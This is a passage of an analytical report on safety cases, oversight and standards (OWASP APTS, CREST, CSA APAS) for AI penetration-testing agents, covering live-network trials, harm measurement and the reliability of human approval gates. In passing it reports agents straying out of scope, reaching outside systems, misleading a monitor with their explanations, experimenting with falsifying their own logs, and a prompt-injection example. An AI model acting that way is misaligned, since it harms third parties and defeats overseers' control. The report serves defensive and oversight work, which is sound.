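The trend in capability gives a rough guide to how long a safety case can last. Suppose the evidence would still be good enough for agents that can handle tasks *k* times as long as those tested, and that the length of task agents can handle doubles every *d* months. The case then lasts about *d* × log₂ *k* months. AISI says only that the length doubles every few months. If *d* is 4, a case with a twofold margin lasts four months, and one with a margin of 1.5 lasts a little over two. At that rate, a case renewed once a year would need an eightfold margin.

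The formula covers only capability, but behaviour can change abruptly from one model to the next, as the replays show. Recent models have also exceeded AISI's earlier trends. A new model therefore has to trigger a review, regardless of the date on the safety case.

A dynamic safety case is one that its owner keeps updating as evidence arrives. Lee and colleagues explain that this is difficult for systems that change continuously, because somebody has to collect and check evidence without pause, track its versions and revise the argument when the AI's behaviour changes. The three obstacles they list are too much operational data, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards and reliable tools.

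Most of these obstacles matter less to an evaluator than to a company with a product in use. Before each evaluation, AISI knows which model, tools and cyber range it will use. Someone with the authority to stop the evaluation can check these against a one-page list of the safety case's conditions and refuse to start if any has changed.

A check at the start can miss behaviour that appears late in a long run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of that model, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. The paper recommends that controls rely more on live data and "recurrent authorization" than on tests before deployment. In an evaluation, an alert from the live monitor would then suspend the safety case,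 and somebody would have to approve it again before the runs resumed.

### What a test loses without the internet

An agent cut off from the internet can't look up a manual, fetch a published exploit or install a tool that the testers forgot, so its score may understate the model's real ability. Irregular defends access for this reason, saying in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that "controlled internet access" is sometimes critical because threat scenarios lose fidelity without it.

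AISI's later work suggests that this loss is sometimes small. On Zero Energy, with the internet off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, though internet access might still have made them faster or cheaper. A weaker model may depend more on downloaded tools. An evaluator could measure the difference by choosing a range that the model solves only some of the time and running the same exercise with and without a library of tools inside the sandbox. If the scores barely differ, the case for a live connection is weak.

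Controlled access can provide much of what AISI wanted. AISI's stated purpose was to let the agent download tools, but the access it granted was far broader. Staff could instead copy tool collections and documentation into the sandbox between runs, so the agent would need no live internet connection. The agent could request anything missing and wait for a person to approve and fetch it. This would slow the test, and the agent would be less likely to find useful things that the testers hadn't expected.

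Filtering a live connection is difficult. A list of permitted sites would probably include GitHub, an obvious source of hacking tools, but the worst episode took place there. The filter would have to let agents read the site but not log in or post. Even a connection meant only for reading needs testing, since OpenAI's agents had used a web cache to write to an outside service. AISI now says it will require active justification for internet access. A good justification would cover what the agent needs online, why a stored copy won't do, which actions the network blocks and who is watching.

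AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until then, and could now resume most of its work. AISI (2026) later said the changes were based on the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

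A store of tools cannot replace attacks that work through people. Criminals deceive software maintainers, so a test that rules this out may understate what a model could do for criminals. A simulated code-sharing site with simulated maintainers is the safe substitute, but an agent may correctly conclude that the maintainers are fake, and its behaviour may then look excusable. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat an attack under these conditions as important evidence of an alignment failure. Their experiments support this, because Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

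## AI agents on working networks with people watching

In the 2026 incidents, nobody stopped the agents before they reached outsiders. Lin, Jones and colleagues took more care in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), which compared AI agents with professional testers on a live university network. A person watched every agent throughout its run. Staff and students were using the same machines, so the case for the trial's safety relied mainly on this supervision.

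### A live network in 2025

The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and had about 8,000 machines. Seven of its 12 subnets (sections of the network) were open to the public internet. The university already scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a harness they built. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and hands tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from three companies. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

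| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Rank out of 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 1st, and nine places from 3rd to 13th | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7th | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11th | not given |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 14th | not given |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 15th | not given |

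The other three agents found nothing. The ranking adds points for severity to points for technical difficulty, although clients usually care most about weaknesses that are easy to exploit. The researchers say the sample was too small for statistical tests, so the order could easily change in a second trial. All the models are now several generations old.

The paper's summary says that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that some versions cost $18 an hour, but the version that beat nine professionals cost about as much as a human tester. Neither price includes the people watching. If a watcher earned a tester's $60 an hour and watched one agent, the $18 version would cost $78 an hour.

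Excluding duplicates, six of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were invalid, compared with one of the professionals' 71. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Someone has to check such reports, and the hourly price doesn't include this additional supervision cost.

Two of the agents that found nothing, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models and never refused. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also found across the field that base models often refuse tasks they carry out inside an offensive harness. A behaviour argument based on a model's refusals therefore has to specify the harness too.

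### Watching and stopping

Computer science students on the research team, who had networking and security experience and were trained by the university's IT staff, watched each agent's actions in real time. They could kill the agent's process, shut down the machine it ran on or cut that machine's network connection. The last two would have worked even if the agent's software had stopped responding. Someone in the IT department also watched the network's logs for signs of trouble on the machines being tested.

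The researchers had also written down what a watcher should stop. Out-of-scope activity meant contact with any system outside the listed address ranges, including suppliers' and cloud providers' systems. Unsafe activity included anything that could cause an outage, destroy data permanently or lock people out of their accounts, and any attempt to deceive people. The agents' instructions were to identify disruptive attacks without triggering them. AISI's prompt the following summer had no comparable rule about the wider internet.

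Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity from any participant. This is a good result but fairly weak evidence about the agents. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, so apart from some short follow-up trials, the evidence comes mostly from two ARTEMIS runs. An agent that strays in 21% of its runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's evaluation, would have about a 62% chance of completing two runs without straying.

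Because no agent went out of scope, the trial also doesn't show how quickly a student would have noticed. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, which is a lot for one person to follow. The organisers of a future trial could measure reaction time with drills, inserting a harmless out-of-scope command without warning the watcher, and a safety case could then cite the result.

### Newer results

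Newer results come mostly from practice systems. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports a best success rate of 69.3% among 19 models tested on 300 controlled servers. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73% of 120 AI-agent teams completed at least one challenge in a 72-hour contest, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. People supervised the AI teams, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. Judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, today's agents would probably do much better on the university network than ARTEMIS did.

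There is less evidence about real networks. *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine by someone who compared AI tools with human testers side by side, judges the tools much faster and at least as accurate. But Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that a review of 111 studies found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, argue that current benchmarks do little to predict which agents will do best on real targets. The university trial supports them. ARTEMIS and CyAgent, both running on GPT-5, scored 48.6% and 45.9% on a standard set of capture-the-flag exercises but came 7th and 15th on the live network.

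Practice exercises also reward behaviour that a client would forbid. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) gives the example of repeated password guessing, which is acceptable in an exercise but restricted on a working network because it can interrupt the business. A client therefore can't tell from a high score what the agent might break during a real test.

### A pilot that counts the damage

In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford pilot, Ho scored useful findings and damage separately. Four models each spent 30 minutes on two sandboxed targets, a business web application and a simulated water-treatment plant. Ho compared each report with a list of the target's actual flaws. Every 20 seconds, an automated checker tested whether the service still worked for an ordinary user and, in the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Other checks counted exposures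 of personal records, views of pages containing credentials, and unsafe changes to the plant.

| Model | Target | Flaws found | Service checks passed | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Web application | 7 of 11 | 65% | 4,659 record exposures, 28 credential views |
| Claude Haiku | Water plant | 8 of 10 | 17% | 1 unsafe change |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Web application | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 record exposures, 33 credential views |
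| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Water plant | 2 of 10 | 100% | None |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Both | 1 of 21 | 100% | None |
| Qwen3 235B | Both | 2 of 21 | 100% | None |

The three most productive runs all caused some harm, while the models that found little caused none that was recorded. In a real plant, the run that found the most flaws would have caused an emergency. Anyone monitoring only whether the site was up would have seen nothing wrong with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's run on the web application. That run's 21,619 exposures include repeated views, so fewer people would have been affected.

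Ho calls this a pilot. Each model had one run on each target, so a model's consistent habits can't be separated from chance, and Ho could afford only small models. The combined safety score also has problems. Its risk part is 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is a weighted total of recorded harms. Runs with no recorded harm scored 0.69 instead of 1, which implies a fixed penalty of about 0.45 that the paper does not explain. Claude Haiku's unsafe change to the water plant lowered the score only to 0.61, while reading records in the web application lowered it almost to zero. Ho chose the weights by hand and recommends calibrating them against expert judgement. A safety case should cite the separate measurements instead of the combined score.

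The checker could also serve as a control. A harness that paused the agent after, say, three failed service checks in a row would react within about a minute, whether or not the person watching had noticed.

### Where testing firms keep people in charge

CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity companies, surveyed 62 providers in 19 countries about their use of AI. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% use it in penetration testing and that 76% had increased their use over the past year. Most use it where a person can check the output before it matters. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* says that 47% use AI for reporting and 44% for scanning and listing systems, but only 9% use autonomous agents, which is five or six firms if all 62 answered that question. The respondents were accredited companies, which may be more cautious than the rest of the market.

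People keep control of the riskier stages, including exploitation, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another, according to *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments*, a summary by Packetlabs, a CREST member firm. At a CREST round table in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, one participant described themselves as the AI guard rail.

This division assumes that the early stages are fairly safe, which isn't always true. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can degrade important services much as a deliberate attack would. An agent can also scan systems that are out of scope. In a home lab, Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, asked an agent only to survey a private copy of a practice website, but it surveyed the public copy on the internet instead. Buchanan fixed this by restricting the agent to the lab's own addresses, a control that doesn't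 depend on anyone watching.

Checking the output also takes work. *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* reports a survey of 158 practitioners by a company that sells AI testing tools. Of those who use AI to generate findings, 87.8% said the findings need significant manual validation. Jones reports that using AI does not directly lead to savings, partly because firms have to invest in validation and review. In July 2026, CREST opened an accreditation for the use of AI in testing.

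### How much one reviewer can judge

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person, so noticing a bad action in time seems to be less of a problem. But the person still has to judge every request correctly, and the evidence on how well people do this is discouraging.

The best measurements of how well people supervise AI agents come from coding tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. A better test is to give people requests known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

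Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why people who had just started let through 83%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without weighing the evidence, may be part of the explanation. Some testers may also not have understood what the commands did.

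Suppose a penetration testing agent makes 600 requests in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each will need 3 hours and 20 minutes, but that is only long enough to read each command and compare its address with the scope. Working out whether a command might crash an old server could take two minutes, and at that rate the 600 requests would take 20 hours.

Suppose six of the 600 requests are dangerous and all come after the fiftieth. If the reviewer stops 5% of dangerous requests, the chance of stopping at least one of the six is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A professional tester on a client's network may well do better than the people in Anthropic's test, but the tester's job is harder in one respect, because nearly every request in a penetration test looks like an attack.

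Anthropic has an interest in these figures, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier. According to Hyrax, the classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. If the person and the classifier made mistakes independently, adding the person would raise this to only about 90.5%. The classifier's result may not carry over to hacking, since Anthropic's filter for its coding agent would have missed nearly all of the research model's actions in the Irregular incident.

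Asking people fewer questions should help more than telling them to concentrate. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read them. In a penetration test, a person could approve the plan for each stage, and the harness could automatically refuse any address outside the scope. If fixed rules settled 570 of the 600 requests, the reviewer would have up to 16 minutes for each of the other 30.

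The rules should limit what the agent reads within scope, as well as requiring it to ask before it changes something, because the recorded harm in Ho's web application came from reading. A cap on how many personal records the agent may open would deal with this. The reviewer should also see the raw command and its target before the agent's explanation, because explanations can mislead, as Mythos 5's misled Anthropic's monitor.

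### Audited ranges or live systems

If people can't reliably supervise an agent, one answer is to keep it away from working systems. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that defenders build strong offensive agents but confine them to audited cyber ranges, which would be faithful copies of real systems with strict network isolation and tamper-evident logs of every action. Developers would use what these agents discover to train and release separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a model's own safeguards are too brittle to rely on, partly because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack.

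The 2026 incidents support their view of the safeguards, but the agents involved were working in test environments when they reached outsiders. The proposal therefore depends on how well the range is isolated. Testing that isolation is easier than predicting what an agent will do on a client's network.

The main argument for live testing is that a copy of a network leaves out what its builders don't know about. Testers in the university trial found default passwords on server management controllers, which a live test can find because nobody chose which machines to include. The university had been scanning the network monthly, and it fixed every vulnerability the testers found before the researchers published. Another argument is that criminals will use agents on live systems whatever defenders decide. Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections, but not the objection that a copy leaves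 things out.

Although this argument is unsettled, selected security companies can already use OpenAI's most advanced cyber models in their work for customers, including penetration tests, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI recommends extra monitoring and human oversight for higher-risk work with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built to carry out requests that ordinary models may refuse. The approval figures suggest that this advice needs a specific number, such as the most requests one reviewer may handle in an hour.

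The choice between testing on a live network and testing on a copy should depend on whether the owner can undo a mistake. A university can restart a crashed web server, so a live test seems reasonable if it has an address filter, limits on data access and a human monitor who has passed drills. A water company can't take back a wrong dose of chemicals once people have drunk the water, so it should let the agent attack a copy of the plant and have its own engineers check the findings on the real one.

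## Three standards for AI penetration testing: OWASP, CREST and the Cloud Security Alliance

Lin and colleagues wrote their own rules for what a watcher should stop. A company buying a test has to ask the seller what rules apply, and three standards published in 2026 can help it judge the answer. In April, OWASP published requirements for the testing platform, meaning the agent, its harness and the controls around it. In July, CREST began accrediting firms for their use of AI in penetration tests. In November, the Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, set out rules for deciding how far to rely on an agent's results.

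### What the OWASP standard requires

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that runs free, open projects on software security. Its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026) has 173 requirements in eight domains. The latest version in late November 2026 was 0.1.0, an early draft.

| Domain | Requirements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Setting the limits of a test and keeping the agent inside them |
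| Safety controls | 20 | Rating and limiting harm, emergency stops, undoing changes, the sandbox |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approval gates, monitoring, when to call a person, operators' qualifications |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | Rules for four levels of independence |
| Auditability | 20 | Logs and evidence, and protecting them from tampering |
| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Attempts by the target to mislead the agent |
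| Supply chain trust | 22 | The AI provider, data handling, keeping clients' data apart |
| Reporting | 15 | Checking findings, rating confidence in them, disclosing coverage |

OWASP's *APTS* sorts its requirements into three cumulative tiers. The 72 requirements in Tier 1 describe a platform that stays in scope, stops immediately when told to and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, for a total of 157, mostly so that outsiders can check the logs and findings. Tier 3 adds 16, for a total of 173, and is meant for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous testing.

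These are some of the main requirements. All are in Tier 1 unless marked otherwise.

- **Scope.** The platform must validate the rules of engagement (SE-001), check the scope before each action (SE-006) and keep a list of systems it never touches (SE-009). The agent must not be able to change the scope (MR-012), and a list of permitted actions must be enforced outside the model (SC-020).
- **Impact limits.** The platform must rate possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability (SC-001), limit its traffic (SC-004), and monitor the target's health and halt automatically (SC-010). Tier 2 adds a running risk score (SC-007), so that many small actions can add up to a large one.
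- **Approval gates.** A person must decide before any irreversible action (HO-010). If nobody answers a request in time, the platform must fall back to something safe (HO-003).
- **Emergency stop.** The platform needs a kill switch (SC-009) that also saves a record of what the agent was doing (HO-008). Tier 2 adds an external watchdog (SC-017) and lets more than one operator use the switch (HO-009).
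- **Audit logs.** The platform must log its decisions, with its confidence in each (AR-004) and the alternatives it considered (AR-006). It must link log entries in a hash chain (AR-012), in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change to any entry shows.

A hash chain protects entries already in the log, but it doesn't stop an agent that writes its own log from adding false ones. APTS requires the audit trail to be kept separate from the agent (AR-020), but only from Tier 2 upward. OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying their own records in July, so a client should probably insist on AR-020 whatever tier the seller claims.

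Tier 1 includes 13 of the 19 human oversight requirements but only 6 of the 20 safety controls, and a sandbox whose boundary holds (SC-019) is required only from Tier 2. A safety case for a Tier 1 platform would therefore depend heavily on human supervision, but in tests, reviewers of AI agents have missed most of the dangerous requests put to them.

Tier 3, the top tier of APTS, adds less than its name, Comprehensive, suggests. At least 11 of its 16 new requirements are marked SHOULD rather than MUST, and by convention in technical standards a SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason. Round-the-clock staffing (HO-019) is also only a SHOULD, at Tier 2, although all the main alarms in OpenAI's July incident fell on weekends.

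### Four levels of autonomy and one database flaw

APTS also defines four levels of autonomy, described in *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an anonymous critique published a week after the standard. At L1 (Assisted), a person chooses every action, and the tool carries out one technique and stops. At L2 (Supervised), the tool can string several steps together within one phase of the test. At L3 (Semi-Autonomous), it can carry out a complete attack within limits a person approved beforehand. At L4 (Autonomous), it runs continuously, handles several targets and finds new ones itself.

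Suppose an agent is testing an online shop. A server that is in scope and in use by customers returns an error suggesting that the search box passes visitors' input straight to the customer database. The agent's goal is to prove the flaw, because a proven flaw is worth much more to the client than a suspected one.

An agent could prove a flaw that exposes a shop's database by reading the database's version number, reading a customer's record, adding a row or deleting a table. Reading the version number would harm nobody, but deleting a table might close the shop.

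At every level, the platform confirms that the server is in scope, that it isn't on the list of systems the platform must not touch, and that the proposed action is on the permitted list. It also rates the harm the proof could do and logs the decision. Tier 2 platforms, but not Tier 1 platforms, must also have safeguards specific to production databases (SE-010). The levels differ in who decides whether to go ahead.

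| Level | What must happen before the agent proves the flaw |
|---|---|
| L1 | The tool reports the error and stops. A tester chooses the method of proof, the target and the settings, and the tool runs it once. |
| L2 | The tool may scan further, but must ask before it moves from discovery to exploitation. A tester approves the proof, and may be able to change it first. If nobody answers, the tool does not go ahead. |
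| L3 | The agent compares the proof with the kinds of action a person approved before the test. If the proof is covered, it goes ahead without asking. If not, it stops and alerts someone. |
| L4 | The agent makes the same comparison, but nobody may look at an ordinary result until a periodic review, which the anonymous critique describes as weekly. Deleting the table would still need a person's decision. |

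At L2, much depends on what the tester thinks they are approving, because the approval gate sits between two phases. One click on "proceed to exploitation" might cover both reading the version number and reading a thousand customer records. The request should specify what evidence the agent will collect to prove that the exploit works.

At L3 and L4, the person makes the important decision before the test, when nobody knows about this flaw. APTS provides for a scale from automatic, through approval, to prohibited (SC-006, Tier 2). For the shop, the client could make reading the version number automatic, require approval for opening a customer's record or adding a row, and prohibit deletion. If the client wrote only "database testing permitted", the agent would have no reason to prefer reading the version number.

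The requirement about irreversible actions applies at every tier, but it doesn't clearly cover reading the customer's record. Reading the record changes nothing in the database, but its disclosure to the agent's operator can't be undone. The confidentiality rating should cover this if whoever sets the thresholds takes reading as seriously as writing. In Ho's pilot, the target kept working throughout the run with the most recorded exposures of personal data.

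The shop's server might also return a prompt injection, which is planted text that the agent takes for an instruction. For example, an error message could include a false statement that the agent now has permission to test the backup database. APTS requires the platform to detect and reject claims of authority (MR-005) and attempts to persuade it to widen the scope (MR-010). If both defenses fail, the agent wrongly treats the backup database as permitted, but the scope check outside the model should still refuse the database's address.

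After the proof, the platform must check that it has left the shop's systems intact (SC-015). Tier 2 also requires a record of changes the platform can undo (SC-014) and automatic cleanup (SC-016).

The autonomy requirements AL-004 and AL-007 conflict unless each applies only at its own level, because AL-004 rules out automated chaining of steps and AL-007 provides for it. A seller who claims "APTS Tier 2" therefore tells the buyer little without also giving the level. L3 also seems to have a gap. Tier 2 includes the requirement to carry out whole attack chains within boundaries, but the requirement to verify containment for L3 and L4 (AL-028) is in Tier 3, so a platform could meet all 157 Tier 2 requirements and run whole attacks without that verification.

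### Who checks, and who wrote the rules

OWASP does not certify anyone. It charges no fee, requires no outside audit, and accepts a company's assessment of its own platform. The company documents its conformance, and OWASP supplies a template for the claim.

Self-assessment lets a small firm or an in-house security team start at once, and each requirement has a number that a buyer can cite. Astra's *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* advises asking a seller how it handles SE-001 instead of asking about "scope controls" in general. A client can also write the numbers into a contract, which gives a false claim a consequence that OWASP doesn't provide. But whoever fills in the template usually wants a particular answer, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

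Astra, a security company, also has a commercial interest in the answers. It sells autonomous penetration tests and advertises them alongside OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*. The standard's project page names two leaders, Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma. The anonymous critique points out that both work for Astra, as did every technical reviewer and named contributor at the time.

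The critique warns that Tier 3's demanding requirements may match what Astra's product already does, which would make the standard a barrier to smaller competitors. It doesn't allege that anybody intended this, and it doesn't compare the product with the requirements. Most of the Tier 3 additions are SHOULDs, so the barrier may be lower than the critique suggests.

The critique makes several technical objections that don't depend on Astra's motives:

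- Some requirements are hard to verify. One says that the platform must detect and flag "instruction-like patterns", without defining a pattern or setting an acceptable rate of false alarms. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a platform passes.
- Language models don't behave the same way twice. An agent may find a flaw on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, and the critique finds the standard's provisions on reproducible findings too slight for the size of the problem.
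- A target might feed an agent false facts, which it stores in its running picture of the network and acts on later. The critique says APTS barely touches this.
- The standard treats the platform as one decision-maker, although developers increasingly build groups of specialised agents that pass work to each other.
- An L4 agent is meant to discover new targets, but its scope must be immutable, and the standard doesn't explain how both can be true.
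- When an agent reasons about a client's data, that data may go to an outside AI company's servers. The critique calls the standard silent on this.

The objection about groups of agents looks stronger since July, when one of OpenAI's agents found credentials and hundreds of others used them. The objection about immutable scope could probably be met if the client fixed an outer boundary, such as a range of addresses, and let the agent choose targets only inside it. The agent could then discover a new server without widening its own permission. The last objection seems overstated, because OWASP lists data handling under supply chain trust, and one Tier 1 requirement covers sensitive evidence (AR-015). But a general duty to handle data carefully is weaker than a duty to tell the client which company's computers will process its customers' records.

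Nobody seems to have answered the critique point by point. The nearest thing to a reply is SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026), which introduces a conversation with Behanan and presents APTS as a project that Astra began, OWASP governs and anybody can contribute to. By November the project page listed 14 contributors. Over time, open contribution reduces the risk that one company will control the standard, provided that people from other companies take part in the decisions.

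Buyers should also check which level a seller means. APTS calls L2 "Supervised" and L3 "Semi-Autonomous", while Astra's buyer's guide calls L2 "Semi-Autonomous" and L3 "Supervised Autonomous". A client told that a tool is "semi-autonomous" could wrongly expect it to ask before exploiting anything.

### CREST accredits the firm

CREST, which already accredited penetration testing companies, opened applications for its AI accreditation on 28 July 2026. Its AI requirements come in two parts. Domain 7, a new section of its general requirements for companies, covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI and how open it is about that use. Annex B to its penetration testing standard covers the use of AI in tests. CREST says the annex is meant to provide assurance that firms use AI "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way".

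An outside assessor examines the firm against these requirements, so the firm can't pass by filling in its own checklist. This is the main difference from APTS. CREST says 85% of the providers it surveyed expect clients to demand more transparency about AI, so firms have a commercial reason to apply.

The accreditation is optional for CREST members. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that nobody held it at launch. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told the magazine that it comes under CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes, so CREST can act against an accredited firm that breaks the rules. CREST's AI Charter, which more than 100 organisations had signed in June, is a voluntary commitment.

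The first ten firms passed CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. They are Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. More than 50 members had started the process by the July launch. The charter has a little over 100 signatories, who make up more than 10% of CREST's membership, so the first ten firms are roughly 1% of members.

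CREST's assessment is independent of any one firm but not of the industry, because the firms it assesses are its members and the AI Working Group that drafted the requirements works with them. An industry body can have good reasons to be strict, since one careless member damages the others' reputation, but it also has a reason not to set requirements that most of its members would fail.

Accrediting a firm doesn't establish how it will use AI in a particular test. The firm might change its model or harness between tests, and might use AI only to draft reports for one client while letting an agent exploit live servers for another. CREST's announcement described the annex only in general terms, so a client still needs to ask the firm which agent it will use, how autonomous the agent will be and who will monitor it.

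CREST has a separate standard, Security Testing of AI, that is easy to confuse with this one. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that it launched in August and assesses whether a firm is competent to test AI systems. It covers the whole system around a model, including its prompts, data sources, memory and tools. Applicants must hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. A bank that wants experts to attack its customer chatbot should look for the August accreditation, while the July one is relevant if the bank wants to know whether a firm uses AI responsibly when testing its network. A firm that used an agent to attack the chatbot would ideally hold both.

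### How far a client can rely on the result

An agent can stay in scope and cause no harm but still produce a worthless report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), released on 4 November, mainly addresses this problem by setting out when an auditor, assessor or customer may rely on the evidence from an autonomous test, and for what.

APAS replaces a general claim such as "our AI does penetration tests" with a string of eight codes. They record whether the agent had the source code, the type of test, how independently the agent worked, how much people collaborated with it, how strong the results are, how far the test reached across network boundaries, which declared set of tools and limits applied, and how far a reviewer may rely on the outcome. The last code is R1 if the results are supplementary evidence, R2 if a reviewer can use them to extend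 other testing, and R3 if they can replace a named part of a penetration test, provided the relevant rules and the assessor allow it. A claim covers only the combination that the evaluator tested.

The strictest rules concern coverage. Suppose the online shop has 50 systems, and the agent finds 20 and tests them all. By its own count, it has tested everything. APAS states that a system "SHALL NOT improve its apparent coverage by discovering less", so for the stronger claims someone other than the agent must establish what there was to test. The shop's own inventory isn't enough for those claims, because the owner may have forgotten something. The evaluator must direct the search or use a separate discovery tool. The report must then list the other 30 systems as materially untested.

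An agent's finding counts as confirmed only when the evaluator reproduces it by following recorded steps, without relying on the agent's account. If repeating the attack would be destructive, the evaluator may accept evidence captured the first time, but must label it. Many harnesses use a second model to check the first one's findings, but APAS doesn't accept the two models' agreement as confirmation. The checker must examine the target again. The false login that ARTEMIS reported in the university trial would have failed this check.

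The report must also give the share of findings that turned out to be false or exaggerated. For ARTEMIS, this would have been at least 27%.

APAS addresses critics' complaint that agents produce different results from run to run. For the stronger claims, testers must decide before they start how many runs to do and how to combine the results. They must report what each run found, so they can't run the agent ten times and publish only the best result. They must also measure how much the runs differ. APAS suggests the Jaccard index as one measure, which is the number of findings two runs share divided by the total number of distinct findings. If two runs each find eight flaws and four appear in both, the index is 4/12, or about 0.33. The testers could report twelve flaws by counting those found in either run, or four by counting only those found in both, so readers need to know which method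 they chose.

The same reasoning applies after a repair. Suppose an agent finds the shop's database flaw in 70% of its runs, and the shop's repair does nothing. A single new run would miss the flaw 30% of the time and make the repair look successful. APAS therefore requires the retest to repeat the recorded steps, and prohibits treating an agent's failure to rediscover a flaw as proof that the flaw is gone.

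A claim also lapses when the system changes materially, and remains invalid until an evaluator tests the system again. Material changes include a new model version, different tools, a change to the system prompt or control logic that affects the agent's decisions, and accumulated memory that materially alters them. AISI lacked a rule of this kind in July, when it tested Mythos 5 under a judgement it had made about earlier models.

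### Safety rules in the Alliance's standard

APAS is mainly about results, but some of its safety rules are more exact than OWASP's. Each engagement must have named parties who can stop it, including at least the target's owner. The stop must work from outside the agent's decision-making and within a declared maximum time. If the monitoring, the logs or the stop channel fails, the agent must suspend its attack until the failed part works again.

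For each stop channel, the record must show at least one use, from the authorised person to the point where the agent halts. This would catch a stop button that doesn't work, which the evaluator could miss by confirming only that the button exists. It wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need.

When the test ends or is stopped, the testers must list every account, password or connection the agent created, and say either that they have removed it or who now owns it. In AISI's evaluation, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

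APAS classes actions as read-only, reversible by the owner, or irreversible. If nobody declares a class, everyone must treat the engagement as irreversible. In the more autonomous tests, an agent that plans a chain of steps must have the approval required for the worst step it could reach before it takes the first. If proving the shop's flaw could lead to deleting a table, the agent would need approval for deletion before reading the version number.

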